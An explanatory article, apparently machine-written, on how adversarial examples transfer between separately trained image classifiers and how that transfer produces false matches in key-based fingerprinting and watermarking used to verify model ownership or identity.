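# Transfer of adversarial examples between independently trained neural networks, and false matches in key-based model verification

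## Adversarial examples, independent models and keys

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. In an early demonstration, the image classifier AlexNet labelled quite different photographs "ostrich" after changes that a person could hardly see. Such examples often also fool a second network that other people trained separately, and researchers call this transfer.

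Transfer lets attackers prepare an attack on a model they have never had access to. It also complicates identifying a model from its answers. The owner of a model can keep a secret set of unusual inputs, send them to a model on someone else's server, and count how many answers match those on record. Many of these sets consist of adversarial examples. The method assumes that a model with a different origin will answer differently, and transfer puts that assumption in doubt.

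### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one of a fixed list of labels. For images, $x$ is the list of pixel values. A neural network computes a score for each class, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and returns the most probable class. Training adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly the network does on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

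A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score and the classifier's answer changes from one to the other. The closer an input is to the boundary, the smaller the change needed to alter its label. Two networks can give the same labels to nearly all ordinary photographs and still have boundaries in different places.

### How to make an adversarial example

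Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image $x$ and a classifier $f$, they looked for the change $r$ with the smallest Euclidean length that made $f(x+r)$ equal a label of their choice while keeping every pixel in its legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser, and found an adversarial example for every image they tried. The result depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

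Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a much cheaper way to find a good direction, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ records, for each pixel, how the loss would respond to a small increase in that pixel. The formula keeps only the sign. Every pixel whose increase would raise the loss goes up by $\varepsilon$, and every pixel whose decrease would raise it goes down by $\varepsilon$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest alteration allowed, here in the maximum norm, which means that no single pixel may move further than $\varepsilon$. (Budgets in the Euclidean norm limit the total length of the change instead, so the two kinds of number do not compare directly.)

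Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small step has such a large effect by starting with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the worst-case step of size $\varepsilon$ per value shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For an image with 150,000 values, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the score moves by 10.5 although no pixel visibly changes. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions mostly cancel. The explanation assumes that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur, and the measured error rates fit that assumption. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, the method produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

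One step follows the gradient at the starting image only, and the gradient changes along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated the step many times at a smaller size $\alpha$, recomputed the gradient each time, and clipped the result so that it never left the budget around the original image:

$$x_{n+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_n + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_n, y)\right)\right)$$

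The iterated attack makes finer changes than the single-step attack and, at modest budgets, fools the classifier more often. Neither version guarantees an error, so anyone who needs a working adversarial example has to test each candidate on the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues treat the iterated attack as projected gradient descent, a general method for maximising a function within a permitted region, and start it from random points near the original image. They ran it from 100,000 starting points around a single image, and the final losses were very close together. The end points were clearly distinct, so one image yields many different adversarial examples of about equal strength.

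### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

The attacks so far push the loss on the correct label upwards and leave open which wrong label comes out. These are untargeted attacks. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label $t$, and the only change to the procedure is that each step now lowers the loss on $t$:

$$x_{n+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_n - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_n, t)\right)\right)$$

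Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks because untargeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with many similar classes, tended to produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They chose the class the network rated least likely as the target, so a dog might be classified as an airplane. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) defines both kinds of attack by the set of labels the attacker will accept, which is a single label in a targeted attack and every incorrect label in an untargeted one.

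An identification scheme that compares answers label by label counts a second model's mistake as a match only if the first model gave the same wrong label.

### Why check a model through queries alone

The oldest reason for verifying a model with keys is that it may have been leaked. *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017) describes a company that suspects an online service is running its trained network, which someone has copied bit for bit. A licence breach, in which a customer with a lawful copy sells access to it in violation of the terms, looks much the same from outside.

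A thief can also copy a model without stealing its file. In model extraction, the thief sends queries to a model, collects the answers, and trains a new model on them. Training a smaller or newer model on another model's outputs, with or without permission, is called distillation. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the AI developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. US agencies later made similar accusations against six China-based firms, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026). These are allegations, and none of them depended on a key, but they explain why developers want a way to test whether one model was derived from another.

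Customers also have a reason to check which model they are using. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider saves memory and computing costs if it advertises a large language model but secretly serves a smaller one, or a quantised version that stores its parameters at lower precision. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited unofficial resellers of access to well-known language models and found that 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check based on their answers. They caution that a match supports a claim of identity but does not prove it.

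The party asking the question cannot inspect the model's parameters in any of these cases. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) distinguishes white-box verification, which uses the weights or internal activations, from black-box verification, which uses only the model's answers to specially prepared inputs. Recent work on hosted language models still uses the black-box approach. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a trusted auditor holds secret verification material but sees only what an ordinary user sees.

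### Source, derived and independent models

The owner makes the secret inputs from the source model and queries the suspect model. The suspect model may be a derived model, meaning a copy of the source model or a model obtained from it. Besides distillation and extraction, the common ways to derive a model are fine-tuning (further training on new data) and pruning (deleting weights or neurons that contribute little). All four can leave the model about as accurate as before while shifting its decision boundary.

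An independent model is one trained for the same task without access to the source model or its outputs. Two teams' models count as independent even if the teams used the same public dataset and network design, and differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

Whether a lightly modified copy should match depends on the purpose of the test. An owner looking for stolen models wants a quantised copy to match, while a customer who paid for the full-precision model wants it to fail. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) distinguishes auditing from fingerprinting for this reason, and notes that fingerprinting methods have failed to detect quantised substitutes.

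### Keys, watermarks and fingerprints

A key, also called a trigger set or fingerprint set, is a secret set of inputs with recorded labels, used to test a suspect model. An input's recorded label is its key label, which a matching model must return. Le Merrer and colleagues observe that ordinary test images make a poor key, since every accurate classifier labels them correctly and would therefore match. The useful inputs lie near the decision boundary, where the predicted label depends heavily on the particular model.

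An owner can obtain a key in two ways. A watermark is a key whose answers the owner trains into the model. In a simple version, the owner collects images unrelated to the task, assigns each a random wrong label, and fine-tunes the model until it returns those labels. This changes the model and may reduce its accuracy. A fingerprint is a key that the owner obtains from a finished model without changing it, by making adversarial examples on that model and recording the wrong labels it returns. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, state the premise that decision boundaries differ markedly between models even when the training data are the same.

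Adversarial examples can also be used in a watermark, where transfer may make false matches less likely. Le Merrer and colleagues generate adversarial examples and fine-tune the model until it classifies all of them correctly, so the key labels are the correct ones. If one of these examples fools an independent model, that model fails to match on it, whereas with the usual fingerprint, being fooled is the first step towards a match.

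The checking procedure is the same for both. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, surveyed 16 schemes, eleven watermarks and five fingerprints, and fitted them all into one pattern in which a judge runs the suspect model on the key and counts. For a key with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and key labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the match rate of a suspect model $S$ is

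$$\text{match rate}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[S(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. If the match rate exceeds a decision threshold, the judge declares that the suspect model comes from the source model.

### One check, step by step

Suppose an owner has a classifier for ten kinds of object. The owner takes ten photographs that the classifier gets right, turns each into an adversarial example, and records the classifier's wrong answers as key labels. The decision threshold is 0.7. The owner then sends the key to two services, one running a fine-tuned copy of the owner's model and the other running an independent model.

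| Input | True class | Key label | Copy answers | Independent model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | dog | dog | dog |
| 2 | truck | automobile | automobile | automobile |
| 3 | deer | horse | horse | horse |
| 4 | ship | airplane | airplane | ship |
| 5 | bird | frog | frog | deer |
| 6 | horse | deer | deer | horse |
| 7 | airplane | bird | bird | ship |
| 8 | frog | cat | frog | frog |
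| 9 | dog | cat | cat | dog |
| 10 | automobile | truck | truck | automobile |

The copy matches on nine of the ten inputs. It doesn't match on the frog, because fine-tuning moved its boundary just enough to classify the frog correctly again, but its match rate of 0.9 is still well above the threshold. The independent model matches on three, so its match rate is 0.3 and the owner does not flag it as a copy.

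The independent model's column shows errors on five of the ten adversarial examples. Only three of them counted as matches, because the model's wrong answers on inputs 5 and 7 were not the ones the key expected. Three matches is still more than the one that a model guessing at random among ten classes would get on average.

### Two ways to be wrong

This check can miss a copy, when a derived model's match rate stays below the threshold, or produce a false match, when an independent model's match rate exceeds it. In the example, the owner would have missed the copy at a threshold of 0.95 and accused an innocent developer at 0.25. Moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely, and it helps only if the match rates of derived and independent models are separated.

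The cost of a false match depends on the use. In an ownership dispute it means an accusation of theft against someone who trained a model honestly. In an audit of a service it means that a substitute passes for the advertised model. (Audit papers often take the honest provider as their starting hypothesis, as Cai and colleagues do, and then "false positive" means an honest provider who gets flagged, which is the reverse of a false match.)

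In the example, the independent model shared three errors, well below the eight needed to judge it a copy. The procedure does not guarantee that gap. If adversarial examples often transfer with the same wrong label, an independent model will produce matches even though it is not a copy, and a dishonest accuser could choose inputs that produce more of them. How much does transfer raise the rate of false matches, and can a key keep that rate low while still detecting copies?

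## What counts as transfer, and how often it happens

In the ten-image example, the independent model misclassified five of the adversarial examples and matched the key on three. Researchers use either count to measure transfer, and they also differ over which examples to include in the total. Two studies can therefore report quite different transfer rates for models that behave alike.

### The transfer rate and its denominator

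Take a source model $A$ and a second model $B$. A researcher starts from images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and makes an altered image $x_i'$ from each by attacking $A$. Some of these attempts are poor evidence of transfer. If $A$ still classifies the altered image correctly, the attack has failed and there is no error to transfer. If $B$ already misclassified the original image, its error on the altered one may have nothing to do with the attack. The strictest definition leaves out both cases and keeps only the set

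$$D = \{\, i : A(x_i) = y_i,\; B(x_i) = y_i,\; A(x_i') \neq y_i \,\}$$

The transfer rate from $A$ to $B$ is the share of these examples that $B$ also gets wrong:

$$T(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[B(x_i') \neq y_i\right]$$

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) count this way in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. Many other studies use a wider denominator. To see how much that can matter, suppose $A$ classifies 1,000 photographs correctly, $B$ classifies 900 of them correctly, and a weak attack fools $A$ on 500.

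| Group of altered images | Number | $B$ wrong on the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ fooled, $B$ right on the original | 450 | 180 |
| $A$ fooled, $B$ wrong on the original | 50 | 50 |
| $A$ not fooled, $B$ right on the original | 450 | 45 |
| $A$ not fooled, $B$ wrong on the original | 50 | 50 |

$B$ misclassifies 325 of the 1,000 altered images, or 32.5%. Among the 500 images that fooled $A$, it misclassifies 230, or 46%. Under the strict definition, the rate is 180 out of 450, or 40%. Including failed attacks lowers the rate and including $B$'s ordinary errors raises it, so a reader needs to know both quantities to correct a published rate.

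All of these conventions are in use. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a large recent benchmark, divides by all adversarial examples, including those that failed on the source. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which covers 306 source-and-target pairs among 18 image classifiers, also includes the failures. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) counts only images that fooled the source, and leaves out those whose correct label is the attack's target label, since an accurate model would give that label anyway. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow formally define transfer to include every image on which the second model's answer changes. Taken literally, this includes an image that the second model got wrong before the attack and right after it,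 although the rates they measure are ordinary error rates.

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the single-step fast gradient sign method, applied to ResNet-50, fooled ResNet-50 itself on 49.2% of the images and a different network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. So on at least 5.4% of the images, VGG-16 was wrong and ResNet-50 was not. Those images count towards the published transfer figure, but they could never be part of a fingerprint, because ResNet-50 gave no wrong answer for the owner to record.

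An owner who builds a fingerprint tests every candidate on the source model and discards those that don't fool it. The owner usually does not know which of the original images an unknown suspect model would misclassify, so examples made from those images stay in. The middle denominator, all examples that fooled the source, therefore suits a fingerprint. For accurate models, it differs little from the strict one.

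Transfer rates can also depend on direction. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that adversarial examples made on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG. An independent developer's risk of a false match depends on the transfer rate from the accuser's model to the developer's, which an average over both directions can hide.

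### Same-label transfer

A transfer rate counts any wrong answer from the second model, but a fingerprint check counts only same-label transfer, in which the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first.

Waseda and colleagues sort the second model's answers into three categories. The model is "unfooled" if it gives the correct label, makes a "same mistake" if it gives the source model's wrong label, and makes a "different mistake" if it gives any other wrong label. The transfer rate is the combined share of both kinds of mistake.

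Suppose a key holds 100 adversarial examples that all fooled the source model. An independent model classifies 40 correctly, gives the source's wrong label on 25, and gives a different wrong label on 35. The transfer rate is 60% and the match rate is 25%. With a decision threshold of 0.5 on the match rate, the judge decides that this model is not a copy. If the judge had applied the same threshold to the transfer rate, it would have declared the model a copy.

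A researcher can also get 42% from the same 100 answers by dividing the 25 shared mistakes by the 60 examples that fooled both models. This is a sensible measure of how often the models agree when both are fooled, but the researcher has to multiply it by the transfer rate to get the match rate.

Transfer rate and match rate can differ only when an input has more than one possible wrong label. A malware detector that outputs only "malicious" or "harmless" has one wrong answer per input, so a second detector that is also wrong must give the same wrong answer. In the example above, its match rate would be 60%. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that targeted and untargeted attacks are the same for the two-class models common in cyber security. With more classes, fooled models give the same wrong label as the source model much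 more often than they would by chance, which is one time in nine with ten classes and one time in 999 with a thousand.

The rate that matters also depends on the key labels. The watermark by Le Merrer and colleagues uses the correct labels as key labels, so the independent model above would match on the 40 inputs it classified correctly. Which wrong labels it gave the other inputs would make no difference.

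Same-label transfer is close to what the literature calls targeted transfer, in which the second model returns the label the attacker chose. After an untargeted attack, however, same-label transfer means repeating the source model's wrong label, which is often a class similar to the correct one. The measurements below show that a second model is more likely to repeat such a mistake than to return an arbitrary target label.

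### The first measurements, on handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer in the 2013 paper that reported adversarial examples in deep networks. They trained six models on the MNIST digits: three linear classifiers that differed in how strongly training penalized large weights, two networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each, and one model built on an autoencoder, a network that first learns to reconstruct its input. For each model, they altered every image by the smallest change they could find that made the model misclassify it. They then tested each set of altered images on the other five models.

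The error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. Transfer between the two hidden-layer networks was modest. Examples from the smaller network caused the larger to misclassify 6.6% of images, and examples from the larger caused the smaller to misclassify 20.3%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is more than the adversarial changes of about 0.06, caused no errors in either network, so the size of the changes alone doesn't explain the transfer.

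Some of the larger figures in that experiment are high largely because they are percentages of all the examples, including those made from images the classifier already got wrong. The most heavily constrained linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the examples made on the smaller network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images, the same images used to make the examples. That pair shows no sign of transfer beyond the classifier's ordinary errors.

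Szegedy and colleagues also tested transfer between networks trained on different images. They split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different shapes, on the first half, and network C, with the same shape as A, on the second. All three had a test error of about 2%. Adversarial examples made on A produced an error rate of 26.2% in B and 5.9% in C. When the researchers enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1 without altering their direction, the error rates rose to 98% in B and 43% in C, while random noise of that size still caused under 3%.

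Two networks that had no training image in common could therefore share many adversarial examples, provided the changes were large enough. This means a developer cannot assume that collecting separate data will prevent a false match in verification. The experiment does not show how likely a false match is, because it recorded only errors, not whether the networks gave the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues reported a year later that models that misclassify the same adversarial example often assign it the same wrong class.

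Papernot and colleagues extended the comparison beyond neural networks, again using MNIST. They tested five techniques: deep neural networks, logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities), support vector machines (which place the boundary as far as possible from the training examples), decision trees (which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the input), and nearest neighbours (which copies the label of the most similar training images). For each technique, they trained five models on five separate sets of 10,000 images. They then made 10,000 adversarial examples on each model, tuning the attack until that model misclassified nearly all of them, and tested these examples on the other four models of the same kind.

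Logistic regression models shared more than 94% of their adversarial examples. Neural networks shared at least 49%, well above the 5.9% that Szegedy and colleagues had found across separate training sets. The attacks were not comparable, because Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification, while Papernot and colleagues allowed each pixel to move by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

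Papernot and colleagues also trained one model with each of five techniques on the full training set, then tested the examples made on each model against all five. Examples made on logistic regression fooled the support vector machine in 91.43% of cases and the decision tree in 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the examples were made on. The size of the changes partly explains that spread, since the attack on the decision tree altered images by roughly a tenth as much as the others did. Even a majority vote of all five models was wrong on up to 44.14% of examples.

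The same paper is best known for its attacks on commercial services, which made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs. Those figures are weak evidence about transfer between independent models, because the attackers first sent each service 800 queries, trained a substitute model on its answers, and made the adversarial examples on the substitute. The substitute was therefore a derived model, and key-based verification relies on high transfer between a model and its copy.

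### A thousand classes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved from MNIST's small grey images and ten classes to ImageNet's photographs and 1,000 classes. They downloaded five trained networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and picked 100 images that all five classified correctly. The sample is small, but all five networks classified the original images correctly, so the second model's ordinary errors don't count as transfer.

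Their main untargeted attack fooled the source on all 100 images, so how failed attacks are counted makes no difference either. The share of examples that fooled another network ranged from 61% (GoogLeNet to the largest ResNet) to 95% (VGG-16 to GoogLeNet). Examples did not clearly transfer better within an architecture family. Those made on one ResNet fooled another 77% to 87% of the time, while those made on VGG-16 fooled the ResNets 78% to 83% of the time.

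The changes behind these rates were large, typically about 23 steps per pixel (root mean square) on the scale from 0 to 255. Random noise of the same size made the networks err on about 14% to 33% of images, so some errors in the main result did not need a carefully chosen direction. When the researchers kept the typical change below 2 steps, the attack still fooled the source network every time, but only 0% to 16% of the examples fooled another network. A larger change does not guarantee transfer for a given image. As the researchers steadily increased the change to one photograph along a single direction, the second network's answer switched from right to wrong and back several times.

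*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports transfer rates near the lower end. It used the C&W attack, which searches for a small change that fools the source model, to make 1,000 examples that all succeeded on that model. Between 7% and 17% of them also fooled a newly trained model of the same architecture. A careful fingerprint would likewise use small changes and check every input on the source model. Under these conditions, an independent developer faces a much lower risk of a false match than the headline rates from ImageNet suggest.

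Targeted attacks made using a single network rarely transferred. For each image, Liu, Chen and colleagues chose a wrong label far in meaning from the correct one, such as "sea lion" for a photograph of a pug. The source network returned the chosen label for every altered image, but other networks returned it for only 0% to 4% of them, even when the changes to the images were larger. Attacking several networks at once raised these rates a great deal.

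The untargeted examples lie in between and are the most useful for understanding a fingerprint. For those made on VGG-16, Liu, Chen and colleagues recorded how often two fooled networks gave the same wrong label. Multiplying that share by the transfer rate gives the match rate each network would have had on a key made of these 100 examples.

| Independent model | Fooled, out of 100 | Same wrong label, among those fooled | Match rate on a VGG-16 key |
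|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78 | 19.23% | 15% |
| ResNet-101 | 83 | 18.07% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 83 | 22.89% | 19% |
| GoogLeNet | 95 | 16.84% | 16% |

GoogLeNet misclassified nearly every example but would have matched on only 16. With a decision threshold of 0.5 or more, none of the four models would have been a false match. But a match rate of 15% is far above the roughly 0.1% that random choice among the 999 wrong labels would give. Two of the ResNets, neither of them the source, gave the same wrong label on 40% of the examples that fooled both. An owner who assumed that independent models err at random would set the threshold much too low.

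Fooled models agree so often partly because their wrong answers for an image fall into few of the thousand available classes. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) examined 115,695 adversarial examples that had transferred from one network to another. In 59.8% of them, the fooled network's answer was among the three classes it had ranked highest for the unaltered photograph. The wrong answers also stayed close in meaning to the correct ones, with 90.6% of the examples made from pictures of living things labeled as another living thing.

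Liu, Chen and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose training data and model they did not know. Of the targeted examples made on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the picture, and 2% received labels close to the chosen target. The researchers judged the labels by eye because the service used its own vocabulary. Still, this is a rare test on a commercial model built by outsiders, and it again shows that causing an error is easier than causing a particular one.

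### When two models make the same mistake

Waseda and colleagues mainly studied whether models agree on the wrong label. They used three collections of small images, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, each with ten classes, and chose 2,000 test images that all the models classified correctly. For CIFAR-10 and STL-10, they trained five network designs from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. They trained each design three times, twice from the same random starting weights and once from different ones, and also kept snapshots of the source model from earlier in its training. This let them compare a source model with both closely related and quite different models.

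In this setting, most transfer was same-label transfer. The share of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the transfer rate in every case the researchers plotted. Both were higher when the two models came from the same family. To measure how similar two models were, the researchers found how far each image had to move in the direction of the attack on the source model before each model changed its answer, then averaged the difference between the two distances. The smaller this difference, the more often the models shared a mistake.

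On ImageNet, by contrast, only 12% to 40% of the examples that fooled two networks got the same wrong label from both. The number of classes is the obvious explanation, since a ten-class model has only nine possible wrong labels for each example and an ImageNet model has 999. But the two studies also used different networks, attacks and budgets, so they do not isolate the effect of class count. Still, a high transfer rate suggests a high match rate for a ten-class model, while the owner of a thousand-class model has more protection against false matches.

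Different mistakes never disappeared, however similar the models were. On STL-10, single-step targeted attacks produced about 20% different mistakes even between two networks with the same design and the same starting weights. They occurred between the source and its own earlier snapshots too. Larger budgets increased the share of same mistakes, but the share of different mistakes stayed level or grew. (The researchers attribute both kinds of mistake to patterns in the data that models use and people cannot see, an explanation that belongs with the causes of transfer.)

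Independent developers are most at risk of a false match when they use the same public design and data as the owner, which is a common way to build a classifier. An owner also cannot expect a modified copy to return every key label, since even an earlier version of the same model sometimes gives a different wrong label. The range of match rates for copies can therefore be close to the range for independent models, which matters for both false matches and missed copies.

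### Rates in a current benchmark

The early studies used a few attacks and small sets of models. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred attacks designed to transfer and tested them under common conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and let each pixel change by at most 16 steps out of 255. The source was ResNet-50 unless an attack required something else. The other standard models were three convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and four vision transformers, which cut it into patches and relate the patches to one another. The table gives a selection of the results, and its last column is the plain average over the seven models other than the source.

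| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Any wrong label* | | | | | | |
| Single step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 28.5% |
| Iterated | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 19.6% |
| Iterated with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 34.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 96.5% |
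| *One chosen wrong label* | | | | | | |
| SU | 100.0% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 77.6% |

The plain iterated attack almost always fools its source model and fools the other models about 20% of the time on average. An attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, does somewhat better. OPS, one of the methods that vary the image or the model during the attack so that the result does not depend on one network's details, fools every model in the table more than 90% of the time. With the source and the budget held fixed, the choice of attack moves the average from about 20% to about 96%, so there is no single current transfer rate for image models.

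The iterated attack's 36.5% on VGG-16 is much lower than the 79% that Liu, Chen and colleagues measured for the same pair of network designs in 2016. The typical pixel in the older study moved by about 23 steps, more than the newer benchmark permits for any pixel, so the lower rate does not mean that networks have become safer. The benchmark tests current attacks, but on standard research models that are mostly several years old, so its rates may not hold for the newest image systems.

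The same benchmark includes models with defences, and the wide denominator makes their results hard to interpret. One model was adversarially trained, meaning that its training data included adversarial examples. It erred on 40.0% of the single-step examples, 39.7% of the iterated ones and 40.6% of those made with momentum. These similar rates suggest that the model would have made most of these errors on the unaltered photographs too. The targeted results support this reading, since SU, CFM and L2T made the model output the chosen label in at most 0.2% of cases. Someone who took the 40% as a transfer rate would conclude, probably wrongly, that this model shares many of ResNet-50's weaknesses.

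Two of the benchmark's warnings apply to published transfer rates. Several newer attacks did no better than older ones when Wang and colleagues tested them under the same settings, which suggests that their inventors had compared them with weak baselines. Several studies also measure transfer on images held in memory as decimal numbers, although an image file can store only whole-number brightness values. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images in a standard format before measuring transfer. An owner who sends a key to a remote service would normally have to save the images this way, and should check that the source model still returns the key labels for the saved files.

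For untargeted attacks, the benchmark reports only whether a model erred, so the upper half of the table doesn't give a match rate. The lower half covers targeted attacks. If an owner makes a key with one of these and records the chosen labels, the targeted rate is the share of key inputs that an independent model would match. A key made from ResNet-50 with SU would have an average match rate of 5.4% across the seven other models. With L2T, the average would be 77.6%, and a decision threshold of 0.7 would wrongly classify six of the seven as copies.

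## Why networks trained separately share weaknesses

An attacker computes an adversarial example from one network's parameters. It is not obvious why the same small change should also fool a second network with different parameters, when random noise of the same size rarely does. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the two networks' gradients, the positions of their decision boundaries and the patterns in the training data. These explanations are compatible, and each rests on premises that experiments can test.

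### Gradients that point partly the same way

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much an attack on one model raises the loss of another. Call the source model $A$ and the second model $B$, and write $\nabla L_A$ and $\nabla L_B$ for the gradients of their losses at the same image. The attacker may change the image by a total (Euclidean) length of at most $\varepsilon$. If a straight line describes $A$'s loss well over that distance, the most damaging change follows $A$'s gradient for the full length:

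$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla L_A}{\|\nabla L_A\|}$$

If $B$'s loss is also nearly straight, it changes by the inner product of this step with $B$'s own gradient:

$$\Delta L_B \approx \delta \cdot \nabla L_B = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla L_B\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attack directly on $B$ would have a cosine of 1 and raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla L_B\|$, so the cosine is the fraction of the direct attack's effect that remains after transfer. The transferred attack has no effect if the cosine is zero, and it raises the probability $B$ assigns to the correct label if the cosine is negative.

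As an example, a two-class model $B$ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, which is a loss of 0.105. Its gradient has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 with $A$'s gradient. $B$ makes an error when that probability falls below 0.5, which is a loss above 0.693.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Loss after direct attack | Probability of correct label | Loss after transferred attack | Probability of correct label |
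|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.105 | 0.33 | 0.405 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 2.105 | 0.12 | 0.705 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 3.105 | 0.04 | 1.005 | 0.37 |

The direct attack succeeds from a budget of about 0.29 and the transferred one from about 0.98, which is $1/0.3$ times as much. The cosine of 0.3 between the gradients corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. Two random directions in the space of small colour images, which have 3,072 pixel values each, typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute value. The gradients in this example are therefore about 17 times better aligned than random directions would be, which is enough for the attack to transfer at a moderate budget.

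The rise in $B$'s loss depends as much on the length of its gradient as on the cosine, so a high cosine alone does not guarantee a large rise. A model with a cosine of only 0.2 but a gradient of length 4 would have a larger rise in loss than the model in the table. Demontis and colleagues therefore call alignment a relative measure of transfer.

The derivation assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the whole perturbation budget. This is plausible for small changes and for models with smooth losses, but it can fail for large changes, as it did for the photograph on which Liu, Chen and colleagues saw a network's answer switch back and forth.

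It also requires the gradients of separately trained models to have a positive cosine. Demontis and colleagues tested this by training several kinds of linear classifier, support vector machines with curved boundaries, and small neural networks to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Each source model was trained on 5,900 images, and each second model on a different 5,900. The better two models' gradients aligned, the closer the transferred attack's error rate came to that of a direct attack, as the formula predicts. They found the same relation in models that classified Android apps as malicious or legitimate.

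Larger networks are not necessarily so well aligned. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares which parts of the input different image classifiers are sensitive to under attack. The similarity was close to zero between two classifiers with ordinary training, and between an ordinary and an adversarially trained one. It was consistently positive between adversarially trained classifiers, even when their architectures differed. The plain iterated attack transferred weakly between the dissimilar pairs and more strongly between the similar ones. This supports the link between alignment and transfer, but it also means that ordinary networks cannot be assumed to be aligned. The plain iterated attack's average transfer rate of about 20% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this.

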